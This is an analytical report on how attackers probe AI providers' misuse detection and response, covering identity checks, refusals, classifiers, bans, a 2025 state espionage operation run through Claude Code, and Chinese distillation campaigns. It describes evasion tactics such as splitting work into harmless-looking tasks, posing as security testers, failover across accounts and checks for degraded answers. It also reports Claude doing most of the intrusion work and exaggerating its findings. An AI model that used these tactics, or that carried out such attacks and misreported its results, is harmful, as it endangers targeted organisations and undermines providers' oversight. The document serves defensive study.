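# How attackers test the detection and response of frontier AI companies, and how providers can defend

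## How AI providers detect misuse and what an attacker can observe

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an AI laboratory that sent more than twelve thousand requests to the company's Claude models, each trying a different technique to extract the reasoning that Claude normally keeps out of its answers. Most of the requests failed, but the laboratory then used the successful techniques in a much larger operation.

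This is an example of probing, which is activity meant at least partly to learn what an AI provider detects and how it responds. A provider is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, that runs an AI model and sells or gives access to it. Providers forbid certain uses of their models, such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons work. They watch for those uses, ban accounts and sometimes investigate whole campaigns. An attacker who knew how well these measures worked could plan around them, for instance by choosing how much to ask the model from one account and how many accounts to keep in reserve.

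Developers connect their software to a model with an API key, a secret code linked to the account that is billed. Someone who steals the key can use the model at the owner's expense, and their requests look to the provider like the owner's. Proxy services, also known as transfer stations, resell or relay access to a model and hide who is using it. Anthropic says these services open thousands of accounts using false identities, bad payment cards and stolen keys. Some of their customers are laboratories doing distillation, which means training one model on another model's answers. Distillation is an ordinary research method, and Anthropic uses the term "illicit distillation" only when it is done covertly, at scale and without permission.

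### From sign-up to ban

Providers begin checking users before the first request. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, the company may ask users for a government photo ID and a live selfie when they try to use certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks; organisations also supply a registration number. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says only that the company "occasionally" needs such proof. Anthropic can also require it when there are signs of resale or of use from countries it does not serve, such as China, Russia and Iran, and it bans accounts that fail. Attackers can see that they face an identity check and whether they passed, but not what triggered it. Because some checks are routine, facing one is weak evidence that an attacker has attracted attention.

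The next obstacle is the model itself, which the provider has trained to decline some requests. Refusals have become harder for an attacker to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model released that September, explains that OpenAI can adjust what the model refuses. For accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, the model declines most "dual-use" cybersecurity work, meaning work useful to both defenders and attackers, that it would normally do. The same request can therefore succeed on one account and fail on another, so an attacker with only one account cannot tell whether a refusal reflects a general rule or their own record. To find out, they would have to compare accounts, which is a pattern the provider can look for.

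In addition to the model's own refusals, providers use monitors, which are automated systems that score requests, answers or accounts for signs of misuse. Most monitors rely on classifiers, smaller AI models that sort text into categories. OpenAI monitors every conversation with a two-tier system. A fast classifier flags conversations that touch on biological and chemical risks or on cybersecurity, then a slower model trained to reason about the safety policy judges the flagged conversations and blocks high-risk answers. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier reads the model's internal activity while it writes. If the activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check runs, then either resumes or ends the answer.

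Below, "probing" always means testing a provider from outside. Engineers also use "probe" to mean a simple classifier of a model's internal activity, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, does in its overview of safeguards.

An attacker may infer from a pause in mid-answer that a request came close to something guarded, even when the answer resumes. Pauses are unreliable evidence, though. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that its safeguards could slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to cybersecurity. OpenAI also runs a separate monitor for the model's own unauthorised actions, which can pause a conversation too, so a pause may be a response to the model's conduct rather than the user's.

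Anthropic gives its users much more to go on. When a classifier blocks a request that arrives through the API, the response normally names the policy area and adds a short explanation. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five areas:

- cyber harm
- biological harm
- the development of competing AI models
- the extraction of the model's reasoning
- a catch-all for other harms

A developer can have many blocked requests passed to a less capable model, and the response then names the model that answered. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the Claude apps show a notice when they switch models, but they block attempts to extract the model's reasoning outright. An Anthropic billing guide adds that a block's category shows which classifier acted, which distinguishes it from a refusal by the model itself. A prober can therefore often learn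 which layer stopped them and why. Anthropic also charges for requests blocked before any output in three of the five areas, to disrupt circumvention at scale.

Honest customers need this information to repair software that a block has broken. Anthropic briefly limited some answers without telling the user, and Fortune (2026) reported that it backed down after protests in June 2026. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's explanation, which includes the drawback of openness: "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust."

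The best available evidence on how much this visibility helps an attacker comes from firms that OpenAI hired to attack its own safeguards. OpenAI told four of them which stage of its defences had blocked a request, and concluded that they could search for weak points far more systematically than ordinary customers could. OpenAI gives no measured comparison to support this judgement, and none of the four firms found a bypass that met its criteria for capability and coverage. OpenAI still leaves information that attackers might use out of the published summary of its internal safeguards report.

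Even a clear block does not show an attacker where the provider draws the line between safe and dangerous requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" raises the false alarm rate, the share of harmless activity that a monitor wrongly flags, and Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. An attacker who gets past the classifier may therefore have reached only the margin and nothing the company most wants to protect. Anthropic says this is true of every bypass of Fable 5 reported by the end of June 2026. The US government evidently took one of them more seriously, at least at first. It imposed export controls on the model after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, and lifted them less than three weeks later.

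The detection methods described so far show the attacker some result within seconds or minutes, but later review of account histories does not. The Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping logs because they can reveal patterns that real-time systems miss, though it acknowledges that this reduces privacy. OpenAI may send an account that crosses a risk threshold to deeper automated review and, in certain cases, to a human reviewer, and it counts repeated attempts against the account. Anthropic warns API customers based on thresholds across the customer's entire account, so an attacker who receives a warning cannot easily tell which earlier requests contributed to it. Anthropic also uses cross-account monitors to combine evidence that no single conversation would supply. When it reviewed thirty days of activity associated with adversarial state institutions, it found roughly 35 distinct research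 efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Providers can review conversations later only if they keep records of them, and some business customers have "zero data retention" agreements, under which the provider keeps none of their conversations. Anthropic lists abuse of these agreements as one way state-linked researchers get around its controls. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it required thirty days of retention even from customers with such an agreement, according to Aragon Research's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5 with Stringent Guardrails*. By September it was offering business customers safeguards that it said gave equivalent protection while still letting it police misuse, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Retention terms are one of the few facts about later review that an attacker can learn without sending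 a request, because customers know their own terms.

Human investigators review cases next, and attackers can't observe this step either. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), trained reviewers read a flagged conversation together with the surrounding exchanges and the user's behaviour over time, then dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. Human review is slow and expensive, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, but people may be harder to fool in ambiguous cases. Investigators may also have reason to delay a ban. Anthropic tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation and then act against all of them, instead of banning them one at a time. An account that still works may therefore be either undetected or under investigation.

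Investigators at one provider may also see only a fragment of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) points out that attackers spread their work over several platforms and sometimes over several AI models. Even so, a fragment can be enough to reveal a larger operation. In OpenAI's report on the same cases, one banned account, which the company linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, gave investigators a view of a large covert influence operation.

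Providers respond to misuse in several ways, and the milder responses are hard for an attacker to see. OpenAI may quietly add monitoring or move an account to stricter blocking before it restricts, suspends or bans anyone. After a ban, it may close the user's other accounts and try to stop new ones. A user banned by Anthropic can still log in, appeal and export at least some data. They know the usual grounds for a ban (repeated violations, an unsupported location or a breach of terms), but these don't reveal which signal led to it. Bans are also so common that receiving one is little evidence that a person reviewed the account. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* lists 11.4 million banned accounts, 398,000 appeals and 42,000 reversals for the first half of 2026. Referrals are even less visible. OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, and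 Anthropic passes intelligence to authorities and other companies, but neither necessarily tells the user.

### What a prober wants to know

An attacker facing these layers would like to know the chance of detection, the time to detection and the reach of the response.

The chance of detection is the probability that the provider flags a given piece of activity, and it depends heavily on whether that activity is a single request or a whole campaign. A prober can estimate fairly easily how often a certain kind of request is blocked, because the result comes back at once. The chance that the provider detects a whole campaign depends mostly on the later layers of detection, which return nothing to the prober. A prober who mistakes the block rate for the chance that the campaign is detected will be overconfident.

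Time to detection is how long a campaign runs, or how many steps it takes, before the provider flags it. Outsiders can't observe this directly, only the time until a block, a warning or a ban, which includes any period in which investigators knew about the campaign but held off acting. If a ban resulted from detection, the account's lifetime is an upper limit on the time to detection, but the provider could have noticed at any point before the ban.

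The reach of a response is how much the attacker loses once the provider acts. The attacker may lose one account, every account of the same user, or the whole network, and the provider may also warn other companies. An attacker with many accounts can count how many stop working together. If some still work, the attacker can't be sure whether the provider failed to connect them to the others or left them open for the time being.

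### Probing, evasion and the hunt for access

Quite different activities can leave similar traces in a provider's records: some blocked requests, some bans, and then traffic that looks different.

Deliberate probing means sending something to see what happens to it. The twelve-thousand-request test fits this definition because the laboratory varied its technique systematically and used the results to decide what to do next. As Anthropic describes it, the test measured only which requests got through. Anthropic reports no attempt to time the bans or count how many accounts were banned at once.

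Attackers can learn much the same things by accident through evasion. Operators whom Anthropic ties to the Chinese company Alibaba used a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and when Anthropic banned the pool, they quickly moved their traffic to a second one. They learned something about how far the ban reached, but nothing suggests that they sacrificed the first pool to find out. Similarly, the Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to extract cybersecurity skills from Fable, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and switched to an older Claude model and a competitor's model because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards.

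An attacker looking for unguarded access may have no interest in how detection works. Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, stole AI API keys during several intrusions and used one of them for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. A stolen key lets an attacker bypass sign-up checks and benefit from the owner's good reputation. The three weeks of use also gave these attackers a rough idea of how long a stolen key can last, though that depends on how alert both the provider and the key's owner are.

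The strongest evidence of deliberate probing would be something the attacker made for that purpose, such as code that records refusals and bans or messages that compare results. Providers sometimes see such material because attackers use the models to write software and plan their work. This is presumably how Anthropic knew why Zhipu's staff changed models. The same Anthropic report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and rebuilt the malware until the products no longer detected it. This was clearly a test of detection, but of security software rather than an AI provider.

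Where no such record exists, the provider has to infer the purpose of the activity from how it is designed. Someone testing a monitor has reason to change one thing at a time, send harmless requests for comparison, or risk accounts on content they have no use for. A small trial followed by a large run that uses only what got through also suggests testing. Adapting after a block is not conclusive, because someone trying to evade the monitor would adapt too. Someone looking for access only needs to check that a key works before using it.

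Providers' own wording does little to distinguish probing from evasion. Anthropic, for example, writes that sophisticated actors "continuously test our safeguards and try to circumvent" its technical measures, which covers both in one sentence. The evidence is also biased, however the cases are sorted, because providers can report only on the attackers they caught. A careful prober who needed just a few ordinary-looking requests would probably not be among them.

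## The 2025 espionage operation run through Claude and whether it was meant to be seen

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into other organisations' computer systems. It attributed the operation with high confidence to the Chinese state and named the group GTG-1002. GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for actors who abuse AI. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that the group attacked about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded against a handful of them.

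The operators chose the targets and built software that assigned the work to many copies of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude mapped a target's systems, looked for weaknesses and, where it got in, collected passwords and data. People approved the important steps, perhaps four to six per campaign according to Anthropic's shorter public summary. Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At the peak, several requests arrived each second.

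The activity escaped notice at first because the operators split it into tasks that looked harmless on their own and posed as security professionals doing defensive tests. According to Anthropic, they were eventually detected because they kept it up for so long. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that studies dangerous uses of its models, testified to Congress that December that the company caught the group within two weeks of its first confirmed offensive activity (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing transcript, 2026). An automated system flagged the activity, and human investigators then spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banning accounts as they found them, notifying affected organisations and coordinating with the authorities. Anthropic published its report on 13 November, about two months after the detection.

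### Why use an American model?

A state espionage group normally wants to stay hidden. This one could have used a Chinese model or run a freely available one on its own machines, where no provider would see the requests. Instead it used Claude, which exposed its targets and methods to Anthropic, an American company that has a threat intelligence team and had already published reports on hackers who used Claude.

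Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found this so odd that she doubted the operation was purely espionage. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, she said that it would have made more sense for a Chinese state group to build something in-house, and concluded, "So they did want to be seen." Her reading, the signalling hypothesis, is that the operation was a message to Washington that Beijing's hackers could do what people feared.

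The measuring hypothesis is that the operation was at least partly a probe of the provider's defences. It is easily confused with the hypothesis that the attackers were sending a message, because detection is useful to the attacker in both cases. A group sending a message needs the right people to hear about the operation, but it doesn't need to know which safeguard detected it. To measure defences, a group has to observe blocks and bans, and it would rather the provider didn't realise it had been tested, since the provider would then change those defences.

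Representative Andy Ogles, who chaired the December hearing, publicly supported the measuring hypothesis. He said of China, "I think they were testing", and added that "they are watching to see how you detected it." Another member, Morgan Luttrell, asked whether the attackers might be watching Anthropic fix the problem so that they could use the knowledge against someone else. Neither offered evidence. Graham replied that sophisticated actors were clearly preparing for the next time and the next model, but he was speaking about attackers in general and did not say that GTG-1002 had been measuring anything. The hypothesis that this operation was a test is an inference from what a clever adversary might do.

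### Testing the explanations

There are also more ordinary explanations. Claude may have been the most useful model for the job, the operators may have expected to go unnoticed, or they may have regarded losing some accounts as routine. All three could be true.

If the group wanted to be seen, its efforts to hide are hard to explain. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that the group used a private network to disguise the origin of its activity, spread the work over many accounts and deceived the model about its purpose. Someone who thinks the operation was a signal could answer that it had to look real to be convincing. That is possible, but then hiding and not hiding would both support the signalling hypothesis, which makes it very difficult to test.

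The operation's speed does little to support Saade's case. Sending several requests a second is conspicuous on a monitored service, but speed was also the main benefit of automating the work. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the same work would have taken about ten people. A group that slowed down enough to look like a human programmer would have lost much of that benefit.

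The operation would also have been an odd way to send a message. It depended on Anthropic noticing the operation, blaming the right country and telling somebody, none of which the group controlled. It also demonstrated the ability of an American model. China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless, according to the Japanese website *Remember Who Did What*. The denial doesn't help to decide whether the operation was meant to be seen, since a government would probably deny espionage whether or not it wanted its rivals to know.

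The public record contains none of the usual signs of deliberate testing, such as harmless requests sent for comparison, which weakens the hypothesis that the group was measuring Anthropic's defenses. According to Anthropic, the group put the operation's results to use. Claude sorted stolen data by intelligence value and created a hidden account for later access, and there are signs that the group passed its access to other teams for longer operations.

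Attacking thirty real victims would also have been a risky way to test a monitor. The group could have attacked its own computers instead, which would have produced much the same requests without alerting a foreign government or a large technology company. Klein said that building the framework was the hardest part and took a lot of human work, though the group could presumably have reused it with another model after a ban.

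This is decent evidence that measuring Anthropic's detection and response wasn't the operation's main purpose, but very weak evidence that it wasn't a secondary one. Recording which accounts Anthropic banned and when takes almost no effort, and a group could do it entirely outside Claude, where Anthropic wouldn't see it.

Claude's usefulness is a better explanation for why the attackers chose it. Graham wrote in his testimony that they likely picked Claude for its skill at coding and at carrying out long tasks by itself. He also said that they "had to use our systems" because restrictions on chip exports had held Chinese developers back. That stronger claim deserves some caution because it was part of an argument for keeping the restrictions, and Anthropic has an obvious interest in being thought indispensable.

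The later behavior of other attackers is more persuasive evidence. Anthropic describes two espionage operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, after it had publicly said that it monitored for such activity. Chinese-speaking operators, probably based in Changsha, ran one of them. The other matched Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*). Neither case shows what GTG-1002 was thinking, but both make its choice of model look much less strange, because spies kept using Claude when the risk of detection was public knowledge.

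It is harder to tell whether the operators expected to go undetected or didn't much mind being caught. The disguises suggest that they hoped to last a while, and they lasted up to two weeks. Other features of the operation would have made losing an account less disruptive. The group had many accounts, and Claude wrote detailed notes throughout, which let the operators resume after an interruption. Any hidden access inside a victim's network would have kept working after a ban until the victim found it. But careful operators would do most of this whatever they expected. It would help most to know whether the group had fresh accounts ready when the bans began, but Anthropic doesn't say.

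The ordinary explanations account for everything in the public record, including the concealment. Signalling fits that record worst. Measurement is plausible as a by-product, but nothing published shows that the group intended it.

### Doubts about the report

Almost everything known about GTG-1002 comes from Anthropic, and outside experts complained about how little it had released. Kevin Beaumont, a British cybersecurity researcher, pointed out that the report contained no indicators of compromise (technical traces, such as network addresses, that help others recognise the same attacker). He wrote that the techniques were off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them, and added, "In terms of actionable intelligence, there's nothing in the report." Klein answered that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with organisations that had agreements with it.

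Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the operation. But she wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, how often people had to step in and how reliable the model's output was. Reliability was a problem for the attackers, since Anthropic itself says Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented passwords.

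Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that outside researchers doubted the headline figure and were much more measured about the importance of the discovery. Anthropic doesn't explain how it counted a unit of "work", so 80 to 90% is best read as a rough estimate of Claude's share. The company also corrected its public summary a day after publication. The first version said the attack made thousands of requests per second, but the peak was thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

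The operation has an entry in MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used public catalogue of attackers' techniques, but the entry draws on Anthropic's account and so adds little independent support for it. The entry calls the group a "likely China nexus" actor, which is slightly more cautious than Anthropic's wording.

A list showing when each account opened, what it was used for and when Anthropic banned it would help a lot in determining whether the attackers were spying or measuring Anthropic's detection and response. The report doesn't include even the number of accounts.

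Anthropic has since become more forthcoming. Its September 2026 report includes indicators of compromise, though no overall figures for misuse. Martin writes that security experts largely applauded the report. It covers later operations, so it doesn't include the missing account history for the 2025 operation.

### What the group could have learned

Whatever its motive, the group would have learned something about Anthropic's defences from the operation. It learned almost at once that its cover story and its way of dividing the work got past the model's refusals. It learned more from the bans. Investigators removed accounts over ten days as they found them, so the group could note the order in which it lost them and compare the early losses with the late ones. For example, if accounts that shared a network route disappeared together, that would suggest Anthropic had used the route to connect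 them. This inference would be uncertain, since accounts can also be banned together because they worked on the same target.

The November report largely revealed the time to detection, which the bans alone would not have done. It gave mid-September as the date of detection and ten days as the length of the investigation, so the group could use its own records to work out roughly how long it had gone unnoticed and how long each account survived after detection.

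The report also showed the group that sustained activity had triggered the detection, and that Anthropic could reconstruct the whole operation even though the operators had divided it up. According to the report, Anthropic had improved its classifiers for cyberattacks, but its early detection system for autonomous attacks was still a prototype, and it was still developing ways to investigate large operations spread over many accounts. An attacker could take that as a hint about where the defences were weakest.

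Graham added at the hearing that Anthropic's detection methods include classifiers and YARA rules, which are patterns that security teams write to recognise malicious code, but he didn't say which had raised the alarm. He also explained some of the evidence for blaming China: the targets, the network that disguised the traffic, and operators who kept Chinese working hours, took lunch breaks and stopped for national holidays. The group can change its working hours fairly easily, which would deprive future investigators of that clue.

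Anthropic kept private some of the details that would have been most useful to the group, including the exact rule that fired, its threshold and the indicators Anthropic had collected. The details it published began to go out of date almost immediately. Anthropic had already changed the classifiers by the time the group could read that its operation had lasted up to two weeks.

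## Distillation campaigns that tested defences before and during extraction

The evidence of deliberate testing is better for a group of Chinese AI companies accused of training their own models on Claude's answers than for GTG-1002. Anthropic has described the trial of twelve thousand requests, and US security agencies have reported campaigns that checked whether providers had tampered with the answers they returned.

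Distillation campaigns are the best documented probing of AI providers, though they may not be the most common. This is partly because a company that trains a model on another model's answers needs a great many of them, so its operation runs for weeks, repeatedly meets the provider's defences, and leaves a long record. Some companies also used Claude to build their tools. SenseTime, for example, had it write distillation software, which gave Anthropic a chance to see how the operation worked.

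### The size of the campaigns

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (each a request and its answer). OpenAI and Google also reported distillation attacks that month, according to the national security website Lawfare. Google's example was much smaller, at 100,000 queries to its Gemini model.

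By September, Anthropic had linked seven Chinese companies to further campaigns: the same three plus Alibaba, Zhipu, Xiaomi and SenseTime. It gave totals for five of the companies.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent or proxy accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | more than 3,500 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | 5,380 in one relay network |
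| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | no figure |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | more than 1,500 |

The totals cover periods of very different lengths, so comparing them directly can mislead. DeepSeek's total is about a twelfth of Alibaba's, but it covers two weeks instead of three months. DeepSeek's daily rate was about half of Alibaba's.

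Anthropic had already given a different figure for Alibaba in a letter to two US senators dated 10 June. The letter reported more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* says the operators mainly targeted software engineering and the ability to carry out long tasks. The two periods overlap, so the 28.8 million can't be added to the 151 million. The account numbers are also hard to reconcile, because in September Anthropic described two main pools of accounts and put the first at nearly 5,000. It may have counted accounts differently or revised which ones it attributed to Alibaba.

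The companies spread their requests over accounts very differently. On its busiest day, the Alibaba operation sent nearly 3 million exchanges, or roughly 850 per account. Moonshot passed almost 300,000 requests to Claude over ten days through its network of 5,380 accounts. That is five or six per account per day, which looks much more like ordinary use. The lower rate isn't good evidence that Moonshot had worked out how much an account could do before Anthropic noticed, because the two companies were doing different jobs. Moonshot was relaying requests from its own customers, who thought they were using its Kimi model. Its network may also have carried other traffic that Anthropic didn't count, which would make the actual rate higher.

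### A trial run before the extraction

The clearest case of testing, the unnamed laboratory's search for ways to extract Claude's hidden reasoning, took only 12,000 requests, about 0.4% of what the Alibaba operation sent on its busiest day. A high rejection rate is poor protection when the attacker can try thousands of variations and keep those that work. If the defences had stopped 99% of the attempts, for example, about 120 working techniques would have remained, and a single reliable one might have been enough. Anthropic doesn't say how many techniques worked.

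The laboratory could tell almost immediately whether an attempt had succeeded by checking whether the answer contained the reasoning. But it could infer very little from a success about whether Anthropic would later discover the whole campaign, as Anthropic eventually did.

Anthropic doesn't say which laboratory this was, how many accounts it used or how large the later operation became. Most importantly, it doesn't say whether it noticed the trial before the extraction began. If it did, trials like this can serve as an early warning, but if investigators recognised the trial only afterwards, from the records, it gave them no chance to prevent anything.

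Only Anthropic has described the case, but it can read the requests, so it can see that each used a different technique and that the later campaign reused the successful ones. These findings need less interpretation than most of its report. Linking an account to a particular company or country is much harder.

A small run before a large one is not always a test. Most of Xiaomi's requests to Claude began just as a free trial of its own MiMo-V2-Pro model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi used the trial to collect coding sessions from developers around the world, then replayed them through Claude to produce training data. If so, traffic jumped because Xiaomi had more sessions to replay, not because it had tested Anthropic's defences.

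### What the operators did after a block or a ban

Alibaba's operators disguised their first pool of accounts with relays through home internet connections, disposable email addresses and virtual payment cards. When Anthropic banned the pool, they moved to a second one so quickly that it must have been more or less ready. They may have expected the ban, or they may have relied on proxy services that always keep spare accounts. Anthropic also found that some of the accounts were carrying requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which fits the proxy explanation.

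If several companies share a proxy service, the service may learn more about a provider's defences than any one customer does. It sees which accounts avoid bans under many kinds of use, and it has a commercial reason to keep them working. A customer could benefit from this experience without studying bans itself. This is an inference from how the market works, since Anthropic has published nothing about what the services record.

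The US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory on these campaigns on 8 September 2026. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China). The agencies list "automated failover between pathways during blocking attempts" among the campaigns' advanced tactics. This means that when a provider blocks one route to the model, software automatically sends the requests by another. The routes include the provider's own API, cloud companies that host the model, services that offer many models through one connection, and transfer stations.

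SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises more of the advisory's technical findings. The companies ran central systems that routed requests to different models and providers, partly by price. StepFun spread its sessions over a pool of employees' accounts. SecureWorld compares the operation's discipline to that of a production system.

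Failover software has to recognise a block, so anyone who keeps its logs has a record of which routes failed and when. With enough records, an operator could estimate how long each kind of account lasts. But engineers also build such software to cope with ordinary outages, and wanting a steady supply of answers is reason enough for a company to install it. Neither Anthropic nor the agencies have published evidence that the operators analysed their failures to learn how detection worked. Failover is therefore best classed as evasion that could produce useful measurements as a by-product.

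According to the agencies, the companies deliberately spread their work over providers and platforms so that nobody could detect all of it from one place, which is why the agencies want providers to compare what they see. Spreading the work also limits what a single provider can learn from its own bans. A drop in traffic after a ban might mean that the operators have given up, or that they have moved to a cloud service or a competitor where the provider can't see them.

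Some companies got around bans by buying answers that other people had already obtained. A ban can stop future conversations, but it can't recover those already sold. SenseTime bought records of users' conversations with Claude from data vendors, which had collected them through intermediaries. MiniMax set up its own proxy service through a shell company, apparently to collect the exchanges of the service's customers. The service offers only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and none of MiniMax's.

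Companies have strong reasons to accept these losses. Just Security, an online forum on law and security, cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis which found that the United States controlled about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. A developer short of chips gains a lot from answers produced on someone else's, and losing a few thousand fake accounts matters little by comparison. When the White House published a memo about distillation in April 2026, Lawfare doubted that the memo's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much.

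### Checking whether answers had been spoiled

Providers can answer a suspected copier's requests but make the answers less useful for training, instead of blocking or banning them. The customer gets no error message, so they can only detect this by examining the answers.

The agencies say that the campaigns used "sophisticated quality evaluation frameworks to detect defensive countermeasures". eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to determine whether providers had altered the model's behaviour to hinder extraction. If the agencies are right about the purpose, these checks are probing in the full sense, because they are meant to reveal a defence, while failover only needs to get around one.

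Anyone who trains a model on collected answers has an ordinary reason to grade them, because bad answers make bad training data, so grading is weak evidence that a company was looking for countermeasures. According to Anthropic, Zhipu had Claude score and filter its training data, and Xiaomi used Claude to judge the quality of certain answers. Either system might have detected a sudden drop in quality even if nobody had designed it to look for countermeasures. Software that compared the answers given to suspicious and unsuspicious accounts would be much better evidence, as would messages between staff asking whether Anthropic had changed something. The agencies may have such evidence, but their summary of the tactic doesn't include an example.

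The finding matters for defence whatever the purpose was. The agencies recommend subtly altering the answers that suspected copiers receive, and SecureWorld reports that they want this done secretly because a copier who knew would take another route. The defence therefore works only while it goes unnoticed, and the agencies say that copiers are checking. It could still be worthwhile if the changes are small enough to escape those checks or if the checking is expensive.

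At least one company, Zhipu, noticed that safeguards were degrading what it extracted from Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and gave up on the model as a result.

### Moving to weaker safeguards

Zhipu was preparing to release a new model, GLM 5.3. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public data about software vulnerabilities into "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They needed a strong model to solve the challenges so that GLM could learn from the solutions. After failing with Fable, they used the top model of another leading American company. They also switched to Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, mainly to grade the other model's answers.

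Anthropic's statement that Zhipu's employees chose these models for their weaker safeguards is unusually direct evidence of motive. It also shows that they compared providers, but not how they did so. They may have run the same challenges against several models and counted the refusals, or they may just have become frustrated with Fable and found the next model easier.

The move was a limited success for Fable's safeguards. Zhipu still extracted cybersecurity material from a leading American model, and used Anthropic's older model to help grade it. The safeguards' benefit to the world depended on how much worse the substitute was, which Anthropic does not report. Anthropic also has an interest in telling this story, because it shows its newest product as better protected than a rival's.

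The US agencies say that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* (Johnson, 2026) notes that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios made a similar accusation in June. Anthropic doesn't describe the Moonshot campaign in its September report. It says that only one of the report's distillation cases involved a model of Fable's class or above, and that case appears to be Zhipu's. Anthropic may have left the Moonshot case out, or the agencies may have had other information. If the agencies are right, Fable was a hard target for attackers who wanted hacking skills but a much easier one for those who wanted general ability. A model can have strong safeguards in one area and weak ones in another, so the weakest provider may depend on what the attacker wants.

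A company that uses several models is not necessarily comparing their defences. The agencies say that the Chinese developers also tried to take the best features of each American model, which would lead them to several providers even if all the safeguards were equally strong. A quick switch to a new model is also weak evidence of testing. SecureWorld reports that MiniMax redirected its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, so if it tested the model's defences before switching, it did so in less than a day. The agencies treat the speed of the switch as evidence that MiniMax was watching Anthropic and had its systems ready, but the company could have done that watching by following product announcements.

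### How good the evidence is

Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it attributes the campaigns to particular companies with "high confidence". It explains little about how it made these attributions, so outsiders have to take them largely on trust. The agencies are a second source but not a fully independent one because, according to SecureWorld, they base their case for sharing intelligence partly on the AI industry's disclosures about proxy networks.

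In the advisory, the agencies date DeepSeek's extraction for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list of models that DeepSeek supposedly copied in that period includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. This may be careless drafting, and it doesn't undermine the general accusation, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the advisory's details.

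Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's development in AI, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment, and Euronext reported that Alibaba didn't immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's June letter. Their silence is weak evidence either way, since companies facing possible sanctions often say nothing.

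China's Ministry of Commerce replied at greater length the day after the advisory. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run newspaper Global Times, that the ministry called the claims groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies also use. It promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese AI companies. Chen and Li themselves complain that the advisory provided no evidence.

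The ministry is right that distillation is common, and the agencies agree that it is a legitimate technique. The agencies object to the false accounts, the disguised routes and the evasion of safeguards, which the ministry's reported remarks don't address. The charge of hypocrisy doesn't address them either. Johnson points out that American AI companies face lawsuits for allegedly training on other people's copyrighted work without permission, which affects how much sympathy the companies deserve but not whether someone tested their defences.

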